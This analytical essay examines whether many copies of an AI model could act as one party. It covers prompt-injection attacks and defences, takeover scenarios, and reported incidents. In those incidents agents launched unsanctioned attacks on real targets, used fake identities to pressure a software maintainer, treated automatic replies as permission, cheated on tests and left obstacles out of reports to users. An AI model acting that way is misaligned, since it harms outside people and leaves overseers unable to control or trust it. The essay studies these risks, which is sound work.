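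Better training methods seem to help. The same researchers rewarded their attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trained the model to check whether each action served the user's request. Fixed attacks then worked less than 0.5% of the time, and attackers with about 250 attempts succeeded in at most 10% of the 40 difficult cases. The retrained model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before. Dhouib and colleagues cut the success rate of attacks on one model from 39.5% to 1.0% while losing only one percentage point of usefulness, though they considered only fixed attacks.

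### Whether complete protection is possible

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no amount of training can solve the whole problem. In slightly simplified form, their argument runs as follows.

1. An autonomous agent has to decide whether to act on some claims that it cannot verify.
2. For some of these claims, there is a possible situation in which the claim is true and acting on it is right, and another in which an attacker has invented it and acting on it is wrong.
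3. The agent has exactly the same information in both situations.
4. It must therefore act with the same probability in both.
5. So the agent cannot block every attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

If an attack looks the same to an agent as a genuine request, and the agent acts with probability p, it carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the genuine request with probability 1 − p. An agent that carries out such attacks only 1% of the time therefore has to refuse 99% of the genuine requests that look the same.

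The conclusion follows from the first three premises. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show that such pairs of situations always exist, because this depends on what the agent can check. They expect such pairs to become common as agents work more independently. Attackers can invent an endless variety of stories, and any one method of checking covers only some of them.

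People face the same problem, and nothing in the argument is specific to neural networks. An accountant who gets an email saying a payment was approved can't tell from the email whether the approval is real, so she phones the manager. The call gives her new information, and premise 3 no longer holds. An AI agent can make similar checks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian themselves mention asking the user, looking up records and using cryptographic signatures. The limit therefore applies to any agent that acts without checking, and the argument gives no reason to think that AI systems must be worse off than people.

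An agent can save time by checking only some requests. Suppose that acting on a genuine request gains B, acting on a false one loses L, and a fraction q of seemingly genuine requests are false. Acting without a check has a positive expected value only if (1 − q)B is greater than qL. If L is a thousand times B, this requires that fewer than about one in a thousand of these requests be false. A sensible agent could therefore confirm a meeting based on an email alone but phone to verify a request to transfer money.

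Today's models make many mistakes that cannot be excused this way. The model that recorded someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor had no hard decision to make about whom to trust, because the action was unrelated to its task. In one of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, a user heading into meetings asked only for a summary of some emails. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply anyway in about half of the cases, even when the email claimed no special authority. A version of Llama trained to resist prompt injection sent one in 85%. In another test, GPT-5.2 contacted outsiders without permission in 65% of scenarios. An explicit rule that such messages needed approval reduced this to 12%, and the same rule eliminated the mistake in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

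Models also too readily believe what they read about their users. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had an AI attacker send emails to an assistant that was not supposed to reply. Fixed emails worked in 0.67% of cases, while emails that the attacker could revise worked in 96.7%, mostly through false claims about what the user had said. A human secretary might remember that the boss had not said those things. A record of earlier requests helps models too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 30% of requests that exceeded its permission when it had no record and 7% when it had one. However, an attacker who can plant false entries in an agent's notes could use them to make forbidden requests look permitted. No human assistants took these tests, and people also pay forged invoices, so the gap between models and people is unknown.

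### Defences around the model

If developers cannot rely on a model to recognise every hostile text, they can limit what it can do after reading one. The best-known defence of this kind is CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025. According to Dhouib and colleagues, CaMeL fixes the sequence of steps based on the user's request, which is trusted, and a program outside the model enforces rules on how each piece of data may be used.

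Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file. The plan contains one payment, so nothing in the file can add another. A strict rule might also forbid payments to any account number from an untrusted file. But the number on a genuine bill comes from the same file, so the rule would also block the payment the user requested. The defence faces the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe.

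Ma and colleagues measured this trade-off for ten defences and five models. Their AI attacker could see only whether an attempt had succeeded and had six rounds to improve its text. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks that agents completed more than any other defence did.

Filters that screen what the model reads gave weaker protection. On the small model GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped all the fixed attacks, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, compared with 52% without a defence. PIGuard and a similar filter also cut completion of ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed text that the agents needed. DRIFT, a defence that restricts the agent's actions, held the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini to 6%. When it protected Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the share of tasks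 completed fell from 70% to 46%.

Two other defences that restrict an agent's actions, Progent and ROPE, seemed to offer a better trade-off. They reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points and kept attack success rates at or below 11% for every type of task. Ma and several of his co-authors also built ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

The attacks succeeded more often when the user's request was vaguer. Without a defence, attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43% of cases when the user had specified the action in full, and in 88% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. Defences such as Progent and DRIFT remain secure in the vague cases partly because they often allow the agent only to read, so it cannot finish the task. This is a problem for anyone who wants agents to handle open-ended work, as it would be for a population of copies trying to run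 businesses or a conspiracy.

Outside checks work best when a developer can write down exactly what must never happen, but nobody can list every form of help that a hijacked agent might give an attacker. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) hid passwords in a system prompt and had an AI attacker pose as a user and try to extract them. This test was closer to a jailbreak than a prompt injection, since the hostile text came from the user. Five defences that relied on the model broke after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attempts each. A simple program that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt had no detected leaks in 15,000 attempts. But the filter and the scoring both looked for exact matches with the passwords or other wording from the system prompt, so both would have missed a password in disguised form. Most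 of the researchers also work for a company that sells security tests for AI systems, which is another reason for caution.

### Many attempts on many copies

Even a very small chance of success adds up if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, this is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and 95% for 3,000. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts down to 1%, a developer would have to lower the success rate per attempt to about one in 100,000.

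These numbers are fairly realistic. Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios, which implies that each attempt had about a 0.09% chance of success, if that chance was constant and equal in all scenarios. At that rate, it should have withstood 320 attempts in 74% of scenarios, but it did so in only 66%. The attackers may have learned from their failures, as real attackers would. But with only 100 scenarios, the difference could be due to chance.

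An attacker can make as many independent attempts on a model as necessary, because the model's weights don't change when an attack fails, and a fresh instance has no trace of earlier attempts unless the operator gives it one. Wang and colleagues' attacker depended on this, since it practised against a copy of KataGo that never learned from its losses. People are harder to attack repeatedly, because an employee who receives a few strange emails becomes suspicious and warns her colleagues. Perhaps human champions have strange blind spots too, and are safe only because no one can play thousands of games against a frozen copy of them.

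An operator can partly compensate for this by watching for repeated attempts, blocking the accounts that make them and retraining the model. That is much harder with an open-weight model, since attackers can practise on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see them.

A text that works against one copy of a model may work against every copy. A message that would deceive one person in a hundred, sent to a million people, would deceive about 10,000 and leave 990,000 who can repair the damage. Identical copies that read it in the same situation will tend to fail together or not at all. The average number of failures could be the same, but the operator of the copies risks losing nearly all of them at once, and running more copies doesn't reduce that risk.

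Copies of a model have different prompts and tasks, and their outputs are partly random, so a text that works on one may fail on another. Yet some attacks work even on models with different weights. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails that their attacker had written for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and sent them unchanged to assistants running on other companies' models. The emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 93%. Old attacks become less effective as developers release new models, as the replayed attacks from the Gray Swan competition show. Replacing models often therefore helps an operator, but not if a million copies all receive the same attack on the same day.

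### Using the weakness against hostile AI

If AI systems turned against people, people might be able to use this weakness against them. The copies in Karnofsky's scenario earn money and find human allies, so they have to read what strangers write. If they still run on the weights their developer trained, and the developer has kept a copy, its staff could practise attacks on an identical model in private for as long as they liked. They might not need AI to carry out the attacks they found, since human experts could carry out the attack on KataGo themselves.

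Attacks that work are hard to find. Human attackers are succeeding less and less often against the most robust models, and the strongest attackers are now AI systems. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, strong models were good at hijacking weak ones, but weak models hardly ever hijacked the strongest. Attackers running on models from three other developers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts. If the hostile copies ran on the strongest model available, people would have to attack them with something weaker or with another copy of the same model, which might share the aims that made the others hostile.

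Hostile AI could also use the same weakness against the AI systems that people depend on. Attackers running on Gemini 4 Argon overcame each of the three open-weight models in 99% of scenarios. If both sides in a conflict use AI, this weakness therefore seems likely to favour the side with the more capable models, which may not be the human side.

A successful attack might also achieve little. In these tests, success meant a single unwanted tool call, and a population of hostile copies could recover from that. To guard against worse, the copies could filter their messages, restrict what each of them may do and check important claims with one another. These precautions would slow them down, which would give people some time even if they never found a message that stopped every copy. People would be unwise to rely on finding one.

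### Which parts are likely to last

This weakness belongs to all three categories. Acting on claims one cannot verify is inherently risky, for people as well as AI systems. AI systems are at a disadvantage only while they are worse than people at noticing when to check, or have fewer ways to check. Better records and a reliable way to ask the user would remove much of that disadvantage without changing the model.

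Models read a single stream of text, generalise patchily from known attacks and have fixed weights. These weaknesses all come from their current design, and progress on them has been uneven. Frontier models went from falling for fixed attacks to resisting them within about a year. KataGo's developer started training it against the ring attack in December 2022, but a new variant of the attack still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version. Gemini 4 Argon resisted its strongest attacker in 66% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 10%, but Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper models, so the difference doesn't measure progress over time. More capable models will also be better attackers, so greater resistance to current attacks may not reduce the number that succeed in future.

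Other parts of the weakness depend on operators, who decide how much an agent may do without approval, which outside defences to run and how many failed attempts to tolerate. They could change all of this now, though the agents would become somewhat less useful. AI systems that had taken control of their own hardware could do the same. The flaws that copies share are harder to fix, because they come from copying itself. An operator could reduce them by running several different models side by side, but would have to train or buy each one and so lose part of the saving that makes copies attractive.

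## Steering by prompts and whether copies share aims of their own

A hostile message can redirect an instance only because instances take their aims from text. Most of that text comes from people entitled to direct the instance, such as the operator and the user. Sceptics can cite this as a reason to doubt that a large population of copies would ever act together.

### Where an instance's aims come from

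Suppose one company is suing another and both use the same model to prepare their cases. The weights are identical, so both instances have the same knowledge of law and the same reluctance to forge evidence. Each company states in its system prompt which side its instance works for. A lawyer on each side then asks for something specific, such as a list of weak points in the opponent's evidence. The instances read files and make notes, which affect what they do next. They end up working against each other, much as two rival human lawyers would.

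Developers train models to rank these sources, usually with the developer's own rules first, then the system prompt, then the user's request, and last the files, web pages and tool results that the instance reads. In training, they set up conflicts, such as a user asking for a discount that the operator has ruled out, and reward outputs that follow the higher-ranked source. The ranking helps resolve conflicts between instructions, but it helps much less when nobody has given an instruction on the point.

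When a task outgrows the context window, the model summarizes its work so far and continues from that summary instead of the full record. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, used such summaries in a test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In most of their scenarios, the model started with standing instructions, a user's request and a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. By editing the summary, they could change the model's record of its earlier work without changing its weights.

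Chance matters too. Software picks each token partly at random, so the same model can act differently when given the same text. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed several security tests in which its models had attacked real systems. In one, an internal model described its targets as simulated, later concluded that they were real, and stopped. But when Anthropic reran the same model from points in that transcript, it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

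### Why a million copies might not be one party

The sceptical argument runs as follows.

1. What an instance works towards depends mostly on its prompt.
2. Different operators and users write different prompts.
3. So copies of one model work towards different ends, some of which conflict.
4. A group acts as one party only if its members work towards a common end.
5. Therefore, a million copies of one model are not one party.

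If this is right, Karnofsky cannot assume that the copies coordinate against humanity. He would be counting workers who serve thousands of rival employers as a single force.

The opposing claim, that copies would cooperate perfectly because they share weights, assumes that the same weights produce the same aims. Sotala made only the weaker suggestion that copies might share one goal. We can think of the weights as determining an instance's aim from the text in front of it. Copies given different texts then share an aim only if those texts lead to the same one, and a model that did whatever its prompt asked would have as many aims as prompts. Even identical aims can set copies against each other. If two copies bid in the same auction, and each aims to win it for its own user, they cannot both succeed.

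Copies with the same weights do not necessarily share beliefs either. During one of the incidents that Anthropic reviewed, its model Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. The company later showed individual pieces of evidence from that incident to fresh instances of the same model, without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to conclude that the evidence came from a real system. Copies that disagree about whether a system is real would have trouble planning together to attack it.

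But Premise 1 of the sceptical argument could be true of ordinary work and false when it matters most. Suppose a copy gives a weight of 1 − λ to its assigned task and λ to some aim that all copies share. It would give up one unit of success at its task only for more than (1 − λ)/λ units of the shared aim. If λ is 1%, that means more than 99 units. The copy would then look obedient in almost everything it did, until it could advance the shared aim a great deal with little harm to its task. Copies could therefore share an aim even though prompts determine what they do in ordinary work.

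Premise 4 is also too strict. Allies in a war often want different things. Copies with different tasks might all find that more computing power or less supervision would help them, and cooperate to get these things. They would need ways to find and trust one another, and their alliance might collapse as soon as their tasks conflicted. But human alliances have the same problems and can still do a lot of damage before they end.

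### Whether models have stable preferences

How much copies have in common depends partly on whether a model has preferences that persist from one prompt to another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) claims that models develop increasingly coherent values as they become more capable. The researchers tested whether a single utility function could describe a model's choices across many scenarios.

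A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that the model prefers whichever of two outcomes has the higher number. No such function exists if a model has circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three outcomes allow eight patterns of pairwise choice, two of which are circular, so a model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three, on average. Ten outcomes contain 120 sets of three, so about 30 would be circular. A model with far fewer than that is choosing more consistently than it would at random.

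However, a model's preferences can be coherent without being stable. One utility function might describe its choices under one system prompt and a different function its choices under another, much as an actor can give consistent answers as Macbeth on Friday and different but equally consistent ones as Hamlet on Saturday. Copies with different prompts share an aim only if at least part of the function stays the same.

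Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether such measurements reveal much about the model at all. They studied surveys that compare a model's values with those of different cultures, and tested three assumptions behind them:

- stability: the result reflects the model rather than the design of the survey
- extrapolability: a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues will agree with it on others
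- steerability: prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture

They conclude that the surveys have significant limitations, because measured preferences shift with the way researchers put the questions.

If a change of wording changes a model's preferences, there is less reason to think that millions of differently prompted copies share a lasting aim. But if prompts can't reliably give a model a particular outlook, the sceptic can't rely on them to determine its aims either. Khan and colleagues studied cultural values, so their results do not directly refute *Utility Engineering*, which covers many kinds of choices. I expect a model to have firm preferences on some questions and hardly any on others.

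Both papers are also from early 2025, and both rely largely on what models say when asked to choose. But a catastrophe would depend on what models do several hours into a difficult task. After one of its own tests went wrong, AISI was able to compare models' answers with their actions.

### Instructions that did not hold

In July 2026, AISI set agents a security challenge on simulated networks and deliberately gave them access to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.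 The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agents' instructions were incomplete. OpenAI (2026) reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI also had not told the agents not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge look impossible to solve within the intended limits. But agents overstepped in some runs even with the instructions they needed.

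In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then examined how much it would have helped Mythos 5 to have better information. They took the record of the most serious case, cut it off just before the attack, and edited the model's summary of its work. Each edit added a piece of evidence that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the situation.

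After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet the evidence of harm did not stop it from attacking, and even after 16 edits it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends somewhat on the question, since the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the target was real. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a model's aims from its survey answers.

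Souly and colleagues ran their test, which AISI published in September, entirely in simulation. The model faced a difficult security challenge, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The researchers counted how often the model carried out a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in outside software that the target uses. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios.

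The researchers then took the ten scenarios where Astra had most often attacked outside targets and added one sentence ruling out anything not listed as in scope. Attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. With so few runs, the true rate after the change could be from about 2% to 20%. Clear instructions therefore made a large difference, but an operator running thousands of copies in similar situations could still expect many of them to attack outside targets.

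In the same ten scenarios, without the added sentence, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. It always got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that the reply was probably automatic.

These results may not carry over to ordinary use. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks.

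Both findings could be right. AISI chose situations where the permitted methods had already failed, which is rare in everyday tasks. A model may overstep less often than its predecessor on average and still go further when it gets stuck. Skill may also explain some of the difference, because models in AISI's test sometimes ran out of time early in the attack.

OpenAI itself found a problem with its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and in late September shelved the release it had planned for October. The company said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model gave up less easily on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk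 of unauthorised actions. If persistence and overstepping tend to occur together, customers' demand for agents that finish difficult jobs will keep pushing developers towards this problem.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of this kind, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users.

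### An assigned task or a lasting aim

A builder who takes a neighbour's ladder without asking, in order to finish your roof, is untrustworthy, and so is one who secretly copies your keys. But only the second is still a threat after the roof is finished, because that builder has an aim that will outlast the job.

The evidence from these tests suggests that the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks rather than aims of their own. AISI concluded that the agents in its July tests acted to complete the challenge it had set. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the four incidents it reviewed, though it had studied only three in depth. It found no evidence that the models pursued any aim beyond their assigned exercises or coordinated with other agents, and in some cases the models tried to end the exercise. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July had also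 come from a security test. Astra's requests for permission fit this explanation too, since an agent with a secret aim has little reason to announce its next move.

But such tests are poorly suited to finding a lasting aim. They gave a model a hard task and recorded what it did to finish, and a model waiting for a better opportunity to pursue another aim could have produced the same record. Investigators also rely heavily on the reasoning that models write down as they work. Anthropic warns that this reasoning can be incomplete, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Anthropic was also judging its own models, although it has asked METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate.

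The copies do seem to share a tendency to disregard limits when a task is hard. If a million copies each have a different task, this tendency could lead to many separate incidents, but the copies would not have a common goal. They would have one if a single operator gave them all the same hard task.

Something like this happened on a small scale in AISI's July tests. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol reused access that an agent from another company had left in the open. Those two agents had different weights but the same task, so sharing a task seems to have been enough to make one agent's work useful to the other. This was more opportunism than conspiracy, and it doesn't show whether copies with opposing tasks would collude. A better test would give copies of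 one model conflicting tasks and a chance to advance something the model tends to favour under any prompt.

### Who writes the prompts

The weakness of being steered by prompts is partly inherent in working for others, because anyone who does so has to take direction, and no set of instructions covers every case. A human contractor might also misread a vague brief. But employees bring their own aims to work, such as advancing a career or supporting a family, and an employer cannot replace these by editing a page of text.

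How far text determines an instance's aims depends on how the model is designed. If *Utility Engineering* is right, models may acquire firmer values as they become more capable, whether or not anyone intends it. Recent trends in obedience are mixed. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5. Among the OpenAI models that AISI tested in September, however, the rate of attacks rose with each release.

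Premise 2 of the sceptical argument, that different people write different prompts, is true today because developers sell the same model to many customers. But a government or company with a million copies could already give them all the same prompt, and they would then be much closer to a single party working for whoever wrote it.

Copies outside human control could do this too. An agent that starts other agents also writes their instructions, so one instance with a harmful aim could pass it on to every copy it started, even if nothing in the weights favoured that aim. A human rebel, by contrast, has to win over followers who already have loyalties. Some of the new copies might refuse, because training also shapes their behaviour, but the instance could replace them as easily as a coup plotter could.

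## Memory that ends with the session

An instance can pass an aim to another instance by writing it in the prompt, because an aim usually fits into a few sentences. Experience is harder to pass on. After weeks on one project, a person knows which approaches failed, which contacts keep their word and why the plan changed halfway through. An instance loses that kind of knowledge when its session ends, unless somebody saves it.

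### What an instance keeps and loses

A fresh instance has what training put into its weights, such as Spanish, tax law and how to program, but nothing from yesterday's session. What it learns on the job has to fit into its context window. The larger windows in common use hold about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour would fill one in 20 hours and then have to continue from a summary. A 2,000-word summary is less than 0.3% as long as a full window.

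External memory is the usual remedy, and products already offer simple forms of it. OpenAI's ChatGPT can save facts about a user and draw on earlier conversations. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code start a session by reading a file of notes on the project, and an agent with disk access can record what it has tried. These notes normally serve a single user or project, so an instance working for one customer learns nothing from notes kept for another.

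An operator can preserve everything in a session, though, by saving the whole sequence of tokens. If the operator loaded it again a month later, the instance would continue as if no time had passed. The operator could also load it into a thousand instances, and each would start with the full experience of the first. No person can share a month's work with colleagues so completely. The limits on what carries over are the size of the context window and what the operator chooses to save.

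### Notes in place of memory

A plan to overpower a government, let alone humanity, would probably take months and have to change as people reacted to it. Whoever revises the plan in May needs to know what went wrong in April. If every instance starts with no memory of earlier sessions, the copies might repeat an approach that has already failed, or contradict what they told an ally last week. Running more copies would not help, since none of them would remember the earlier sessions either.

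But human organisations also rely on written records, so nobody has to remember the whole plan if it can be looked up. Companies outlive all their founders, and a patient's treatment continues through several shift changes a day because each new nurse reads the chart.

However, nurses also talk to each other at the handover, and some of them were there the day before. A nurse who has looked after a patient for a week may notice that he seems different today without being able to say what has changed. People pass on such tacit knowledge mostly by working together. A population of instances is more like a hospital that replaces its whole staff every night and leaves the newcomers only the charts.

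Instances do have one advantage over these newcomers. Everything an instance learned during its session reached it as tokens, so a complete transcript leaves nothing out. But the transcript of a long project doesn't fit in the context window, and whoever shortens it has to guess what will matter later. Reading a record may also teach less than doing the work. A person who spends a month debugging a program gets better at debugging it, while an instance that reads a month of logs gets the information but may not gain the skill.

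Records clearly help with simple questions. They helped Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistants judge what a user had permitted, but a permission can be written in one line. To find out how much notes leave out, researchers would have to run the same agents on a project lasting several weeks, once with their notes, once without, and once with as much of the full transcript as fits in the context window.

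### Ord's half-life

The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of tasks that agents can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating an agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

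Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of these curves. He supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon h, the chance of success is then

P = 2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord suggests this is because a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

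An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a person 16 hours. On a project that would take a person 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, it succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or once in 1,024 attempts on average. Suppose instead that the project is divided into ten 16-hour stages, and that someone can check each stage, save the result if it is sound, and have the agent repeat the stage if it is not. Each stage then takes two attempts on average, and the whole project takes 20. If every failed attempt runs to its end, that is 320 hours of human-equivalent work, compared with about 164,000 hours for 1,024 attempts at the undivided project.

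The saved results do much of what memory does for a person, but only if the next stage can start from them. Projects that divide neatly need memory least. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. It describes the typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only if you know what you have already tried.

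The example also assumes perfect checks. If the checks pass every sound stage but also a fraction e of the failed ones, a stage that passes is sound with probability 1/(1 + e), and all ten are sound with probability 1/(1 + e)¹⁰. That is 61% if e is 5%, but only 16% if e is 20%. Real checks can be poor. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents frequently need close supervision, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that people must work hard to correct. Agents can also cheat. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions when METR tested it.

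A more serious problem is that retrying may not help, because the agent may fail the same task every time. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its horizon of a little over two hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the stages of a project were like this, the chance that the agent could eventually complete all ten by retrying would be (2/3)¹⁰, or about 1.7%. Nearly every project would get stuck, and other copies of the same model would tend to get stuck in the same place. Someone would have to find a different approach or bring in a better model.

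Finally, failures have to do little harm. If that condition holds, a large population of copies doesn't even need the stages. In Ord's model, 1,024 copies working separately on the whole project have a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. That is good enough for a computer program that somebody can test at the end. But conspirators who fail to recruit an official cannot undo the attempt, and about a thousand failed conspiracies would attract attention.

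### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR's May 2026 result for Claude Mythos Preview provides a rough check on Ord's model. METR put the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. If it is exactly 16 hours, Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 16 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 5.2 hours, and a longer 50% horizon would raise the prediction. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives the measured 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts it at 4 hours. Both values are below the prediction, so Ord's model overestimates success on the shorter tasks.

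*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's formula makes them only about three times shorter. But both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so they are not independent measurements. METR (2026) warns that better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

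Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, P = 2^(−(t/h)^k), in which the failure rate can change as the task goes on. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, which changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord puts k at about 0.6 for most AI models and 0.37 for METR's human testers. The table shows what these values imply for a worker with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

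| Failure rate | 80% horizon | Success on a 160-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 5.2 hours | 0.1% |
| Falling, as for most AI models (k = 0.6) | 2.4 hours | 6% |
| Falling, as for human testers (k = 0.37) | 45 minutes | 20% |

With k at 0.6, the undivided project succeeds about once in 16 tries, so dividing it into stages helps much less than in the original example. The ten stages still take 20 attempts, because each is exactly one horizon long. Very short stages become less attractive, because the agent fails most often just after a fresh start.

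The human curve falls most slowly on long tasks. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, as one would expect if memory helps. But he points out that averaging over people of different abilities would produce the same pattern.

Averaging over tasks of different difficulty can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance for each hour of a hard one. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 25% of the two-hour tasks. The failure rate therefore seems to fall over time, even though it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that for this reason no horizon curve with Hamilton's shape can rule out a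 constant failure rate, or even a rising one.

Zhao therefore compared repeated runs of the same tasks in METR's data, which helps to separate hard tasks from bad luck. The comparison gave no evidence that failure rates fall within a task. For five leading models in the older data, it suggested that failure rates do not fall, though this depends on assumptions that Zhao could not verify. In the newer data, the result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing. If failure rates do rise, one possible reason is that mistakes pile up in the context. Some forgetting would then be useful, because a fresh instance starting from good notes would do better than one that kept going.

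The shape of the curve matters most for plans that a single mistake would expose. Such plans need something like a 99% horizon, and Ord notes that estimates of that horizon differ by a factor of 20 between two curves that fit the data about equally well.

### Horizons beyond 16 hours

METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the model's cheating.

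*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the 50% horizon is now 40 hours, Ord's original formula gives the 160-hour project a one in 16 chance of success without any stages. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 1,000 hours, or half a year of full-time work, in about 17 months.

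Models got this far without learning as they work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original paper, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. Its weights stayed fixed during a task, as those of today's models normally do. Fixed weights therefore don't prevent an agent from finishing a week-long project of the kind METR tests.

But METR's tasks suit a worker with no memory of earlier sessions. They are self-contained, so that people and agents can start with the same instructions and little background. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the particular field can be up to ten times faster, according to an estimate that Naam reports. A new hire catches up after some months on the job, but an instance without good notes loses what it learned when each session ends.

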